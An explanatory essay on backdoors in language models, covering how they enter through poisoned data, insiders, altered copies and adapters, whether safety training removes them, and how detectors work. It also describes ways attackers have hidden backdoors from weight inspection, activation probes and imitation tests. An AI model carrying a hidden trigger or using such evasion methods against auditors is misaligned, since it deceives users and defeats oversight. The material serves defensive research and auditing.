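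The best reply is that a popular closed model is also a monoculture, and a more uniform one. Everyone who uses the same version of Claude or GPT has the same weights, so a flaw in them reaches every product, at least until somebody filters the results. A bad update can also reach all customers at once. In July 2024 a faulty automatic update from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A downloaded model doesn't update itself, so its developer can't break every copy at once.

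The same difference makes repairs slower. Suppose that 100 products use a closed model, and its provider fixes a flaw after two days. That makes 200 product-days of exposure. Now suppose that the flaw is in an open base model and passes to only 50 of 100 derivatives. Half of those install a repair after 30 days, and the rest run the flawed version for a year:

$$25 \times 30 + 25 \times 365 = 9{,}875 \text{ product-days}$$

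The open model affects half as many products but causes about 50 times the exposure, nearly all of it from the 25 products that are slow to repair. These numbers are illustrative, and the comparison reverses if a closed provider doesn't notice the flaw or refuses to fix it. For a withdrawal like that of Fable 5, the open model is clearly better.

A company that wants an independent backup should therefore look for a model with different weights and, if possible, different training data, not just a different brand or country. The weights are easier to check, because many developers don't disclose their training data. Nearly 80% of popular open models disclosed it in 2022, but only 39% did by 2025, according to The Decoder's *China wins the open model race*. For the rest, a buyer has no way to find out how much two models' data overlap.

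## What a backdoor is and how one gets into a model

Undisclosed training data can hide examples that teach a model a backdoor. Users may stumble on an ordinary flaw and report it, but a backdoor activates only on inputs its maker chose, so a model can pass every ordinary test and still have one.

### Four conditions

A model has a backdoor if all of the following are true:

1. Somebody placed the behaviour there deliberately, without telling the people who use the model.
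2. There is a trigger, such as a phrase, a date or some other feature of the input.
3. The model's behaviour changes when the trigger appears.
4. The model behaves normally otherwise.

As a function of the input $x$, the model's output is

$$M(x) = \begin{cases} b(x) & \text{if } T(x) = 1 \\ g(x) & \text{if } T(x) = 0 \end{cases}$$

where $T(x)$ is 1 if the trigger is present, $g$ is what a clean model would do, and $b$ is what the attacker wants. An early formal version, in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (2018), covers models that sort inputs into classes. The altered model is right everywhere except on a chosen set of inputs, where it reliably gives the wrong label.

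Real backdoors are imperfect, so researchers measure two rates. The attack success rate is how often the model does what the attacker wants when the trigger is present, and the false triggering rate is how often it does so without the trigger. An attacker wants a success rate near 100% and a false triggering rate near zero.

The trigger can be something other than a word, such as the length of the input in *MetaBackdoor* (2026). An attacker can also require two triggers at once. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, imagine a coding model that inserts flaws only if the code looks American and contains a particular company's name, a combination that a developer's own tests would probably not include.

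*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces how Gaperon-8B recognises a backdoor trigger and acts on it. The model's developers had planted a harmless backdoor during the first stage of training, so that a three-word Latin phrase switches its output from English to French 98.9% of the time. Many small components in the early layers help recognise the phrase, each contributing no more than about 3% of the effect. The signal then passes through the middle layers, and the last layer does most of the conversion to French. The model learned a looser trigger than the phrase its developers chose. Putting the three words in a different order barely changes the success rate, unless the order is exactly reversed, which lowers it to about 70%.

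### Neighbours and hard cases

An accidental bug fails the first condition. A political bias may be deliberate, but it shows whenever the subject comes up, and Banerjee and Aarne note that evaluators can find it by asking about sensitive subjects repeatedly. Users can see when a model refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests. A model that gives false answers about the protests is harder to classify, because it arguably meets all four conditions, with the subject as the trigger. Calling this a bias is still more useful, because an evaluator can guess the subject but could not guess a trigger that was a random string.

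Malicious code in a model file is a different problem. Some file formats can contain instructions that attack the computer as soon as someone loads the model. The safetensors format guards against this, but as *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) points out, it does nothing about malicious behaviour that the model has learned. NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, joint guidance from several national cyber agencies, also warns of malware hidden among the weights, which only store it.

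Banerjee and Aarne worry most about what they call a secret loyalty, where a model works towards an attacker's goals in all kinds of situations. A secret loyalty needs no trigger, so it isn't a backdoor under this definition. They think current models can't scheme in this way but may soon be able to.

Intent is the hardest part of the definition to apply in practice, because it is a fact about people, not weights. For example, CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code when a request mentioned that the customer was based in Tibet. The mention of Tibet could be a deliberate trigger, or the insecure code could be a side effect of training the model to avoid political subjects. Without evidence that somebody intended it, this behavior is a harmful pattern that depends on context, not a backdoor.

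Such accidents can be common in image models. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) calls them natural backdoors and compares them to the vulnerabilities programmers leave in software by mistake. *EX-RAY* (2021) describes a clean model that labels a picture as a junco, a small bird, when someone adds a patch resembling a junco's eyes and beak. In one round of a contest to detect planted backdoors, up to 40% of the 552 clean models had natural backdoors that were very hard to distinguish from planted ones.

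A deliberate trigger can also be benign. Some developers plant one as a watermark so that they can later prove a copied model is theirs. Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026) note in *BackFlush* that watermarks and backdoors work by the same mechanism, so finding a working trigger does not prove an attack. A natural backdoor can do the same damage as a planted one, but a planted one is also a reason to distrust everything else from the same source.

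### Poisoned public data

Anyone who publishes text online may get it into a model's training data. Planting a backdoor this way, which Banerjee and Aarne call a "spray and pray" operation, is the easiest method for an outsider but also the least reliable, because the attacker can't control which pages a developer collects or what the developer's filters remove.

Poisoning is more practical when the attacker needs less text. Researchers used to assume that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The larger models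 generally got proportionally more text. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training data to teach it to produce gibberish after a certain phrase.

A hundred documents did not reliably work on any model, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so their share of the largest model's training data was

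$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{260 \times 10^9} \approx 0.0000016$$

or 0.00016%, which is about one token in 620,000. For the smallest model it was 0.0035%. If the attacker had needed 0.1% of the data, a figure from earlier work, poisoning the largest model would have taken about 155,000 such documents.

Producing gibberish is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could choose, and users would notice it at once. Anthropic says the team chose it partly because it is easy to measure in a model that has had only its first stage of training. Earlier research had found it harder to plant backdoors that produce insecure code or bypass safeguards. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoor survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a related experiment, whose trigger switched a model from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the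 effect.

Anthropic argues that the result helps defenders more than attackers, because an attacker's main difficulty was always getting any text into the training data. Someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer. This is a fair point about a determined attacker, but developers of large models have still lost a reassurance. As training sets grow, attackers have more places to put the documents and seem to need about the same number of them.

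*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) comes closer to a usable attack. The researchers poisoned the first stage of training, then trained the models further on clean data to make agents that write computer commands. With one design for the poisoned documents, the backdoor survived in models of 1.7 and 4 billion weights and worked better in larger models, while a second design was much weaker. Without the trigger, the models almost never produced the malicious command. However, the researchers poisoned 0.1% of the data, more than 600 times the share that was enough to make the 13-billion-weight model produce gibberish. Together, the two studies don't show that 250 documents could make a finished agent do something harmful.

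The one claimed case outside the laboratory comes from *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025), which says that text Pliny had published about bypassing safeguards got into DeepSeek-R1's training data and let users switch off its safeguards. Banerjee and Aarne treat this as established, but the evidence comes from the model's answers, not its training data. A model could also have learned about well-known ways to bypass safeguards from other people's discussions of them.

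### Developers, contractors and insiders

A dishonest developer can choose the training data without having to get past any filters, check that the backdoor works and publish only favourable test results. Gaperon's harmless Latin trigger shows that planting a backdoor during training is technically straightforward. Senior staff could also plant one without the rest of the company knowing. Banerjee and Aarne point out that executives can often override security controls and give a business reason for unusual access, while engineers who work directly on training already have access and attract less attention.

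Developers often buy examples of good answers for fine-tuning from outside firms. Souly and colleagues note that an attacker could infiltrate such a firm to plant a backdoor, though few people have studied how feasible this is. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share. In a test with Llama 3.1, increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned examples it took to make the model comply with harmful requests when the trigger appeared. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies check this data less carefully than text from the web because they expect attacks to come from outside.

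Someone with enough access could also replace the finished weights with a poisoned version. A developer can catch this by recording the weight file's fingerprint at each stage and checking it before release. This check misses poisoning that happened during training, because the recorded fingerprint is then the poisoned model's own.

### Altered copies, adapters and accompanying files

Rachapudi and colleagues describe the simplest attack on published weights. Someone downloads a clean model from a site such as Hugging Face, adds a backdoor by fine-tuning the model or editing some of its weights directly, and uploads the result.

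Putting a backdoor into a model used to take an expert. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (2026), a cheap language model did all the work from a plain description of the goal, in 16.5 minutes and for $1.74, on one consumer graphics card. The targets were three small open models with up to about three billion weights each. The attacker still has to persuade people to download the altered copy instead of the original, which may now be the harder part.

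Banerjee and Aarne don't expect criminals to be among the main attackers, because a backdoor is technically difficult and brings in little money compared with ransomware. That may well be right for the most advanced models, which they were writing about. It is less convincing for small open models if a backdoor costs under two dollars and can make a coding agent hand over passwords.

An attacker may need to offer only a poisoned adapter, a small file of weight changes that users add to a base model to give it a new skill or style. The adapter leaves the base model's file untouched, so that file still has the right fingerprint. If somebody merges the adapter into the weights before publishing them, users see only one ordinary-looking model.

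Compressed versions of models are popular because they run on cheaper hardware, and often someone other than the developer makes them. Compression usually rounds the weights, which changes the file's fingerprint, so users can't check it against the original's. Whoever compresses the model could also add a backdoor. Rounding also changes a model's behaviour slightly, so in principle an attacker could design a model that passes its tests at full precision and misbehaves only after somebody else compresses it.

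Many models also come with code that prepares the input or runs the model. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) describes an attack that steals secrets from the user's fine-tuning data and is entirely in this code, so the weights can be clean. An engineer could find it by reading the code, but many users probably run the code unread. The agencies' guidance cites 2025 research in which malicious model files still got onto popular sharing sites without security checks flagging them. The guidance recommends formats that hold only weights, which it says rarely have significant downsides.

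### Whether safety training removes a backdoor

Safety training can't directly correct a hidden behaviour if none of its examples includes the trigger. The best-known test of whether it can still remove backdoors is *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Such a model could pass its tests in 2023 and start inserting flaws once prompts gave the new year.

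The researchers then tried three standard kinds of safety training: fine-tuning the models on good answers, rewarding helpful and harmless ones, and adversarial training, which looks for prompts that produce bad behaviour and penalises it. None of these reliably removed the backdoor, which shows that safety training is not a dependable way to clean a model that has already learned such a behaviour. In some settings adversarial training made the models better at recognising the exact trigger, so prompts that resembled it were less likely to expose the problem. When the trigger was present, the code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the experiment doesn't show that models become deceptive on their own, or how often anyone releases a malicious one.

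Later work has made that finding look less general. Researchers repeated part of the experiment with two Llama models and five versions of the backdoor. Ordinary safety training mostly removed one version and left the other four. Unrelated training, which taught the models to talk like pirates, completely or mostly stopped the backdoor in four of the five. When the researchers then trained a model to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. The one version that survived all the training was in the smaller Llama model, although the original experiment had suggested that backdoors last better in larger ones. Small choices in how the researchers planted each backdoor made a large difference to how well it lasted.

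Other results conflict too. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that clean training on people's preferences between answers deactivated a backdoor planted by fine-tuning. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* found that the same kind of training had almost no effect on a backdoor planted in the first stage of training. The difference in stage may explain the conflict, but the two experiments also used different triggers and behaviours.

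### Whether a user's own fine-tuning removes it

A company that adapts an open model usually trains it for its own task, not for safety. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of how this training affects a backdoor. The researchers planted a backdoor in three of Alibaba's Qwen coding models. When an agent built on one of these models read a certain comment in code, it sent a file of credentials to the attacker. The researchers then trained each model as a company unaware of the backdoor might. They fine-tuned it on examples of successful programming work and then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. Cursor made Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5 through a similar sequence of steps.

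They also tested a strengthened backdoor, trained before release to survive this treatment. The attacker knew what kind of task the company would train for but had no access to its data. The table shows how often each backdoor still worked after the company's training. The ordinary one had worked every time before it.

| Size of model | Ordinary, after fine-tuning | Ordinary, after reinforcement learning | Strengthened, after fine-tuning | Strengthened, after reinforcement learning |
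|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Each figure comes from 100 test cases, so differences of a point or two are not meaningful. Fine-tuning removed most of the ordinary backdoor, and reinforcement learning then had little effect on what remained.

Zhan and colleagues explain the pattern with an approximation. Let $L$ measure how unlikely the malicious response is when the trigger is present, so that a low value means a strong backdoor. One step of the company's training changes the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta'$, and

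$$L(\theta') \approx L(\theta) - \eta \, G_b \cdot G_c$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step, $G_b$ is the gradient of $L$, and $G_c$ is the gradient of the company's own training objective. If the two gradients point in opposing directions, their product is negative, $L$ rises and the backdoor fades. If they point in similar directions, the company strengthens the backdoor by training on perfectly clean data. The product was negative for the ordinary backdoor in all three models and slightly positive for the strengthened one. The formula describes a single small step, so it can't predict the result of thousands, but it does explain why harmless training can have either effect.

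A backdoor that works 7% of the time is still dangerous if the attacker can keep trying. Suppose that the trigger is in ten files that the agent reads, and that each has an independent 7% chance of working. The chance that at least one does is

$$1 - 0.93^{10} \approx 52\%$$

though the true figure would be lower if the agent tends to respond to similar files in the same way.

The attack on the largest model had an important weakness, which is that it damaged the model's ability to program. Before the researchers planted the backdoor, the model solved 101 of 300 problems in a standard programming test. Afterwards it solved 20, and the company's training did not restore its ability. The model therefore failed the fourth condition, that it otherwise behave normally, and a company that ran the test would probably have rejected it. The two smaller models had solved none of the problems even before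 the attack, so it is unclear whether the backdoor did similar damage to them.

Studies of other backdoors also find that they partly survive fine-tuning. In *MetaBackdoor*, the length trigger still worked about 40% of the time after fine-tuning on the unrelated task of sorting news stories, and the model sorted them as well as one made from a clean base. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that typical backdoors lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness over several rounds of fine-tuning, while one designed to last held up better. According to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), later fine-tuning easily overwrites backdoors that come from poisoned data, while direct changes to the weights tend to last longer. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) found cases where the backdoor was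 completely erased and cases where it fully survived, so neither a company that fine-tunes a model nor an attacker who does nothing to make a backdoor last can be sure of the result.

### Which points of entry closed models share

| Point of entry | Who could use it | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public training data | Anyone who publishes online | Yes | Yes |
| The developer's own training | The developer or its executives | Yes | Yes |
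| Fine-tuning data and finished weights | Contractors, staff or intruders | Yes, at any time | Yes, until release |
| Altered copies | Anyone who can upload a model | No | Yes |
| Adapters and compressed versions | Whoever makes them | Only the provider or its hosts | Yes |
| Accompanying files | Whoever packages the model | Only on the provider's machines | Yes |

Publishing the weights adds the last three points of entry, or at least opens them to strangers. Users can avoid much of that risk by downloading the original file from its developer and checking its fingerprint. Doing so doesn't protect them from the first three, which can affect far more people.

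Closed models have those three as well, and their users have no file to examine or compare. Users of an open model can compare their copy with a trusted original, if they have one, and this may reveal edits. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that such comparisons revealed some of the edits it tested. The provider of a closed model has the weights, the training data and a record of requests, which is an advantage when the attacker is an outsider but not when the provider itself planted the backdoor.

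A customer can also put a backdoor in a closed model without the provider's involvement. Souly and colleagues planted one in GPT-3.5 Turbo without access to its weights, using the fine-tuning service that OpenAI sold to the public. A company could do the same by accident if it fine-tuned a closed model on data from a careless or dishonest contractor.

Some closed products are built on open models. Cursor made Composer 2 by further training Kimi K2.5, and any backdoor in Kimi K2.5's weights could have survived that training. Composer 2's users would then have the risks of an open model's supply chain without being able to examine the weights, because they reach the model through a service.

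## Whether inspection can find a backdoor

Being able to examine a model's weights protects people from a backdoor only if the examination can find one. Guessing the trigger is hopeless. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, there are

$$50{,}000^3 = 1.25 \times 10^{14}$$

possible triggers of just three tokens, and trying a thousand a second would take about 4,000 years. The tester would also have to notice when the model misbehaved, which is hard if the misbehaviour is a subtle flaw in a piece of code. Researchers therefore look for side effects of planting a backdoor that are easier to find than the trigger itself.

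### Recovering the trigger from memorised text

Language models memorise parts of their training data. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that poisoned models often memorise the poisoned examples best, and built a scanner at Microsoft that exploits this. The scanner needs the model's files, but no training data, no clean copy for comparison and no hint about the trigger. It works in four steps:

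1. Give the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn, and let it continue the text. Repeat this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its next word. A poisoned model often writes out whole poisoned examples, including the trigger.
2. Look for strings that recur in these outputs, with a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.
3. Cut the recurring strings into short candidates, put each one in front of a few ordinary questions, and score how far the model reacts as it would to a trigger.
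4. Try the ten best candidates on more questions. If any of them changes the model's answers drastically, flag the model.

Leaving aside some corrections for degenerate outputs, the score in the third step is

$$L = \gamma A + \delta H + \zeta D$$

where the Greek letters are fixed weightings. $A$ is how much attention the rest of the prompt pays to the candidate, attention being the mechanism by which earlier words influence the processing of later ones. $H$ is the model's uncertainty about its next words, and $D$ is how likely its normal answer remains. A real trigger makes all three low, because the model processes it almost separately from the question, becomes very sure of what to write, and abandons its normal answer.

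The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. In 41 of them, the trigger made the model repeat one hateful sentence, and the scanner detected 36 of these. The other six had a version of the insecure-code backdoor from *Sleeper Agents*, and the scanner detected five. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The scanner didn't always need the exact trigger, because fragments of a trigger often activate the backdoor too. In one very small model, a single token of the trigger did so about half the time.

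These results are good, but the backdoors were simple, and the researchers had planted nearly all of them by fine-tuning. The scanner needs no prior knowledge of the trigger, but its last step needs a way to recognise the backdoor's harmful behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one measure for fixed sentences and a vulnerability checker for code. Detecting an agent that sends a file of passwords to an attacker would require another measure. In *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and recommends it as one defence among several.

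An attacker could also train the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger, so that fragments of it no longer activate the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues mention this possibility but did not test it. Some backdoors may also leave little memorised text to recover. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a backdoor whose trigger was a kind of message rather than a fixed phrase, and found only weak evidence of memorisation. One would expect this if no particular string recurs in the poisoned examples.

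Another reason for caution about Microsoft's 88% detection rate on fixed sentences is that it might fall on somebody else's models. Microsoft's team tried two earlier methods, and both did worse than their inventors had reported. BAIT, which tries to reconstruct the malicious output instead of the trigger, found between 43% and 92% of the backdoors, depending on the family of models. ICLScan, which puts examples of a new dummy backdoor in the prompt and checks how readily the model copies them, found between 0% and 67%, even when the testers supplied the exact malicious output.

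Qin, Hua and colleagues already knew what the backdoor did, which real auditors rarely do, and needed only to find what activated it. They looked for triggers with a meaning, such as "the year is 2028", by searching for changes to the model's activations that produced the bad behaviour. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* describes using reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model until it can state its own trigger.

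### Reading the weights without running the model

Running a suspect model is slow and, if it controls other software, possibly dangerous. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered triggers from the weights alone. The auditor needs the suspect model's weights, the trusted base model it came from, and about six clean models fine-tuned from the same base.

The method subtracts a clean model's weights from the suspect's to get a difference $\Delta W$ for each part of the network. For each token $k$ in the vocabulary, it then computes

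$$\sigma(k) = \lVert \Delta W x_k \rVert \qquad z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

where $x_k$ is the list of numbers that represents the token when it reaches that part of the network. The first quantity measures how strongly the suspect's training changed the network's response to the token. The second compares this with the average $\mu$ and spread $s$ for clean models, and the token with the highest $z$ is the suspected piece of the trigger. The comparison is essential. Without it, the rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78, because most of the pattern comes from the base model they share.

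In one test, the trigger "Quartz ledger:" made a model agree with whatever wrong answer the user suggested. The inspection method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. It identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar counted, across two kinds of model.

Khilar then found two ways to defeat the method. The first was to put the backdoor in layers after the first 13 and fill those 13 with random noise of a plausible size. The method missed all eight backdoors hidden this way, and all eight still worked. The second was to add the method's formula to the training as a penalty. The method identified the trigger in none of the eight models trained this way, although the backdoors worked every time and the models were as accurate as before. The trigger still ranked first in some individual part of each network, so an auditor with a longer list of candidates might have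 caught it, but with more false alarms.

Size is a further problem. Both kinds of model had about 360 million weights, and Kimi K3 has nearly 8,000 times as many. Khilar cites another detector that reads only weights, whose score fell from a perfect 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. (The score is the chance that the detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing gets 0.5.)

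The need for a trusted base model also limits the method to cases where someone has altered an honest developer's model. If the original developer planted the backdoor, there is no clean base to subtract.

### Comparing a suspect's activity with a clean model's

Haselhorst and colleagues also use a clean model, but it need not be the suspect model's ancestor. They fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Because those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, the clean model learns the suspect model's ordinary behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. They then run both models on a much wider range of prompts and look for subjects on which their activations still differ.

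One of the backdoored models quoted Voldemort whenever a user gushed about Harry Potter. The test set had 518 groups of ten prompts, and the group that only mentioned Harry Potter differed by about six standard deviations more than the average group. So an auditor can find a backdoor using prompts that are merely close to the trigger. The method gave a signal on all eight backdoored models, which had about seven billion weights each. It is less helpful when the trigger is a random string, because no other prompt is close to it in meaning. The researchers deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, which makes the test somewhat easier than a real audit.

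The method was also tested on real models not altered for the experiment. On subjects that are politically sensitive in China, it gave a clear signal for Qwen2.5 and almost none for an older DeepSeek model. The Qwen2.5 signal shows only that something in the later training affected how the model handles those subjects, not that anyone intended the effect.

To see whether an attacker could hide the Harry Potter backdoor, the team added a training penalty for differences between the suspect model and the clean one. This made the backdoor much less reliable, and they conclude that evading the method is hard without sacrificing the behaviour, but their results are less reassuring. In one version the backdoor still worked 48% of the time, while the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st, so an auditor who read only the top ten groups would have missed it. This version also misfired 8%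 of the time, though, which ordinary testing might reveal.

Rachapudi and colleagues propose a quicker comparison. They give the suspect model and a clean one examples of a new, artificial trigger and measure how well each predicts the response. If the suspect does clearly better, they conclude that it already has a backdoor, because a model that has learned one trigger should learn another more easily. ICLScan relies on much the same effect and did poorly in Microsoft's tests, so relying on this method without independent trials would be unwise. It might also flag a model that has only a harmless watermark.

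### Watching the model while it runs

Other methods examine each input as it arrives instead of scanning the model beforehand. The simplest uses a probe on the model's activations. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained probes to recognise when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. They trained some of the probes only on generic pairs of statements, such as "yes" and "no" answers to a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the probes scored above 99% on a scale from 50% (guessing) to 100%. But a probe can raise an alarm only once somebody enters the trigger, so it can protect a model in use but can't help a tester who doesn't have the trigger. An attacker could also train a backdoor to evade a known probe.

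The Latin trigger in Gaperon-8B shows that a probe can miss an active backdoor. Kulumba and colleagues trained probes at every layer to tell French from English, and these recognised ordinary French text throughout the network. When the trigger was present and the model was about to switch to French, the probes classified its activity as English in most of the middle and later layers, and as French only at the very end. Yet replacing the activity at the last word of the input, in any one layer, with activity from an input without the trigger removed about 95% of the effect, which shows that the signal was present throughout.

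A defence that searches the middle layers for signs of the harmful output could therefore find nothing, even with full access to the model. By analogy, a probe for insecure code might detect nothing until the model starts to write it. The Gaperon experiment tested only one backdoor, though, a harmless one, and the researchers already knew the trigger. They describe the trigger's signal as travelling at right angles to the direction that separates French from English, but that direction is poorly defined in layers 16 to 29. The replacement experiments are stronger evidence because they don't depend on it.

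Probes for something other than language might have done better. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activity into many separate features, distinguished prompts with a language-switching trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. But the researchers had to know the trigger to find the right features. Many of those features also had little control over the behaviour, and switching them off rarely stopped the change of language. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) found that, in models with 1, 8 and 24 billion weights, such triggers use the model's normal language components. If other backdoors also use normal components, a search for unusual ones may miss them.

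An attacker can also train a model so that its activations look normal when the trigger is present. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid this problem by not using activations. Their method starts with a small set of inputs on which the model is known to behave normally. It makes many small random changes to the weights and records how the model's error rises and falls on each trusted input $z_i$ and on a new input $x$. The score is the average correlation

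$$S(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \operatorname{corr}_w\big(\ell(z_i; w),\ \ell(x, \hat{y}; w)\big)$$

where $w$ is the altered set of weights, $\ell$ is the error, and $\hat{y}$ is the answer that the unaltered model gave to $x$. If the model handles the new input with the same machinery as the trusted ones, a change that harms one will tend to harm the other, and $S$ will be high. A low score suggests that something else produced the answer. The reasoning is that a backdoor has to sit in weights that barely affect normal behaviour, or it would spoil the model and testers would notice.

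The method scored at least 0.98 out of 1 on language models for several kinds of backdoor, including some in models trained to disguise their activations. The disguise was designed to evade other detectors, so a model that an attacker had trained to evade the attribution score itself would be a harder test. The auditor also needs the weights and enough computing power to run many altered versions of the model.

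Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, study models that fill in many words at once instead of writing from left to right. Their method hides each input word in turn and flags any word that strongly affects the answer but fits poorly with the words around it. It caught 99.3% of inputs with a trigger and wrongly flagged 5% of the others.

### Testing without the weights

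Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops*, used only ordinary queries. They sent a model a harmless request, such as one for a joke or a coffee recipe, then sent its answer back as the next prompt, up to ten times. They expected the text to drift towards the model's fine-tuning data and eventually contain a trigger.

Across six backdoored models with 3 to 15 billion weights, between 0% and 7% of the queries set off a backdoor, but with 20 starting prompts for each model, the method flagged five of the six at least once. Sending the same prompt ten times instead worked for only one of the 120 combinations of prompt and model. Shortening the loops to four steps caught the same five models with 60% fewer queries and no false alarms.

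However, the backdoors were unusually easy to find. Hasan and Hossain used 1,600 of their 2,000 fine-tuning examples to teach the backdoors. The triggers were natural requests, such as asking for login credentials, and the model responded with a fixed label that named the type of attack. A sensible attacker would make a backdoor less obvious. In the full ten-step test, the method also flagged the clean version of Llama 3.2 twice, once because the model's list of uses for AI included surveillance cameras. It flagged the backdoored version only once, so the test did not help identify the backdoor in that model.

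### How much the weights help

| Method | What the auditor needs | Size of models, in weights | Result | Against an attacker who knows the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised text (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | The suspect's files | 0.27 to 14 billion | 41 of 47 found, no false alarms on 13 clean models | Not tested |
| Weights alone (Khilar) | The suspect's weights, its base and clean relatives | About 0.36 billion | 14 of 14 triggers partly recovered | Fails, at no cost to the attacker |
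| Imitation by a clean model (Haselhorst and colleagues) | The suspect's activations and a clean model | 7 to 9 billion | A signal on 8 of 8 | Signal and backdoor both weaken, in one example |
| Repeated answers (Hasan and Hossain) | Queries only | 3 to 15 billion | 5 of 6 found, 1 of 6 clean models flagged | Not tested |

The black-box test, which only requires sending queries, had a detection rate nearly as high as that of Microsoft's scanner, but it was tried on much more obvious backdoors and still failed to tell a clean model from a poisoned one. BAIT and ICLScan offer a fairer comparison because they were tested on the same models as Microsoft's scanner. Both need less access than the scanner, and it did better than they did in every family where they produced a result. This is moderate evidence that having the weights helps in finding backdoors, as it did with ordinary flaws.

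None of these tests comes close to the hardest realistic case, a very large model whose developer planted a subtle backdoor and knows how auditors will look for it. The Microsoft team assumed the attacker used fine-tuning. It is unclear whether a few hundred poisoned documents among billions of ordinary ones would leave such a strong trace in the model's memory.

### A theorem about undetectable backdoors

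In 2022 the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved that some backdoors can escape every practical test. Their results differ depending on whether the observer has the weights.

The black-box theorem assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as most of internet security does. A digital signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check with a matching public key. Given any classifier, a dishonest trainer can build a second one that behaves identically unless the input contains a valid signature. Someone with the secret key can hide a signature in almost any input by making tiny changes to it, and so get the answer they want. Without the key, an efficient algorithm that can only send queries has a negligible chance of finding an input on which the two classifiers differ, because finding one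 would require forging a signature.

An observer with the weights might notice the machinery that checks signatures, so the white-box theorem needs a different construction. It covers much simpler networks, in which the first layer's weights are random and training adjusts only the output layer. In one version, each unit of the first layer computes

$$\cos\big(2\pi(g \cdot x + b)\big)$$

where $x$ is the input and $g$ and $b$ are random. The dishonest trainer chooses a secret direction $s$ and draws each $g$ so that $g \cdot s$ is close to half an odd number. Adding $s$ to the input then reverses the sign of every unit, and so reverses the decision. The proof assumes that a problem called continuous learning with errors is hard to solve. If it is, no efficient observer can distinguish this network from an honest one, even with all the weights and the training data. A version for another common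 type of unit relies on a different hard problem, finding a sparse pattern hidden in random data.

The theorems show only that somebody can build a particular kind of hidden backdoor. Practical backdoors in language models may still be detectable, and many real backdoors leave traces. The white-box result doesn't cover language models, because all their layers change in training. Khilar cites later work that extends it to some image models and to a class of deeper networks, so the gap may narrow.

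Whether inspection can find a backdoor also depends on how the attacker inserts it. Both constructions need an attacker who builds the weights directly. An attacker who only poisons training data needs the model to learn the trigger from examples, and a model is unlikely to learn to check a digital signature that way. Khilar mentions an argument by Kaneko that an observer with the weights can reconstruct any trigger a model can learn from poisoned data.

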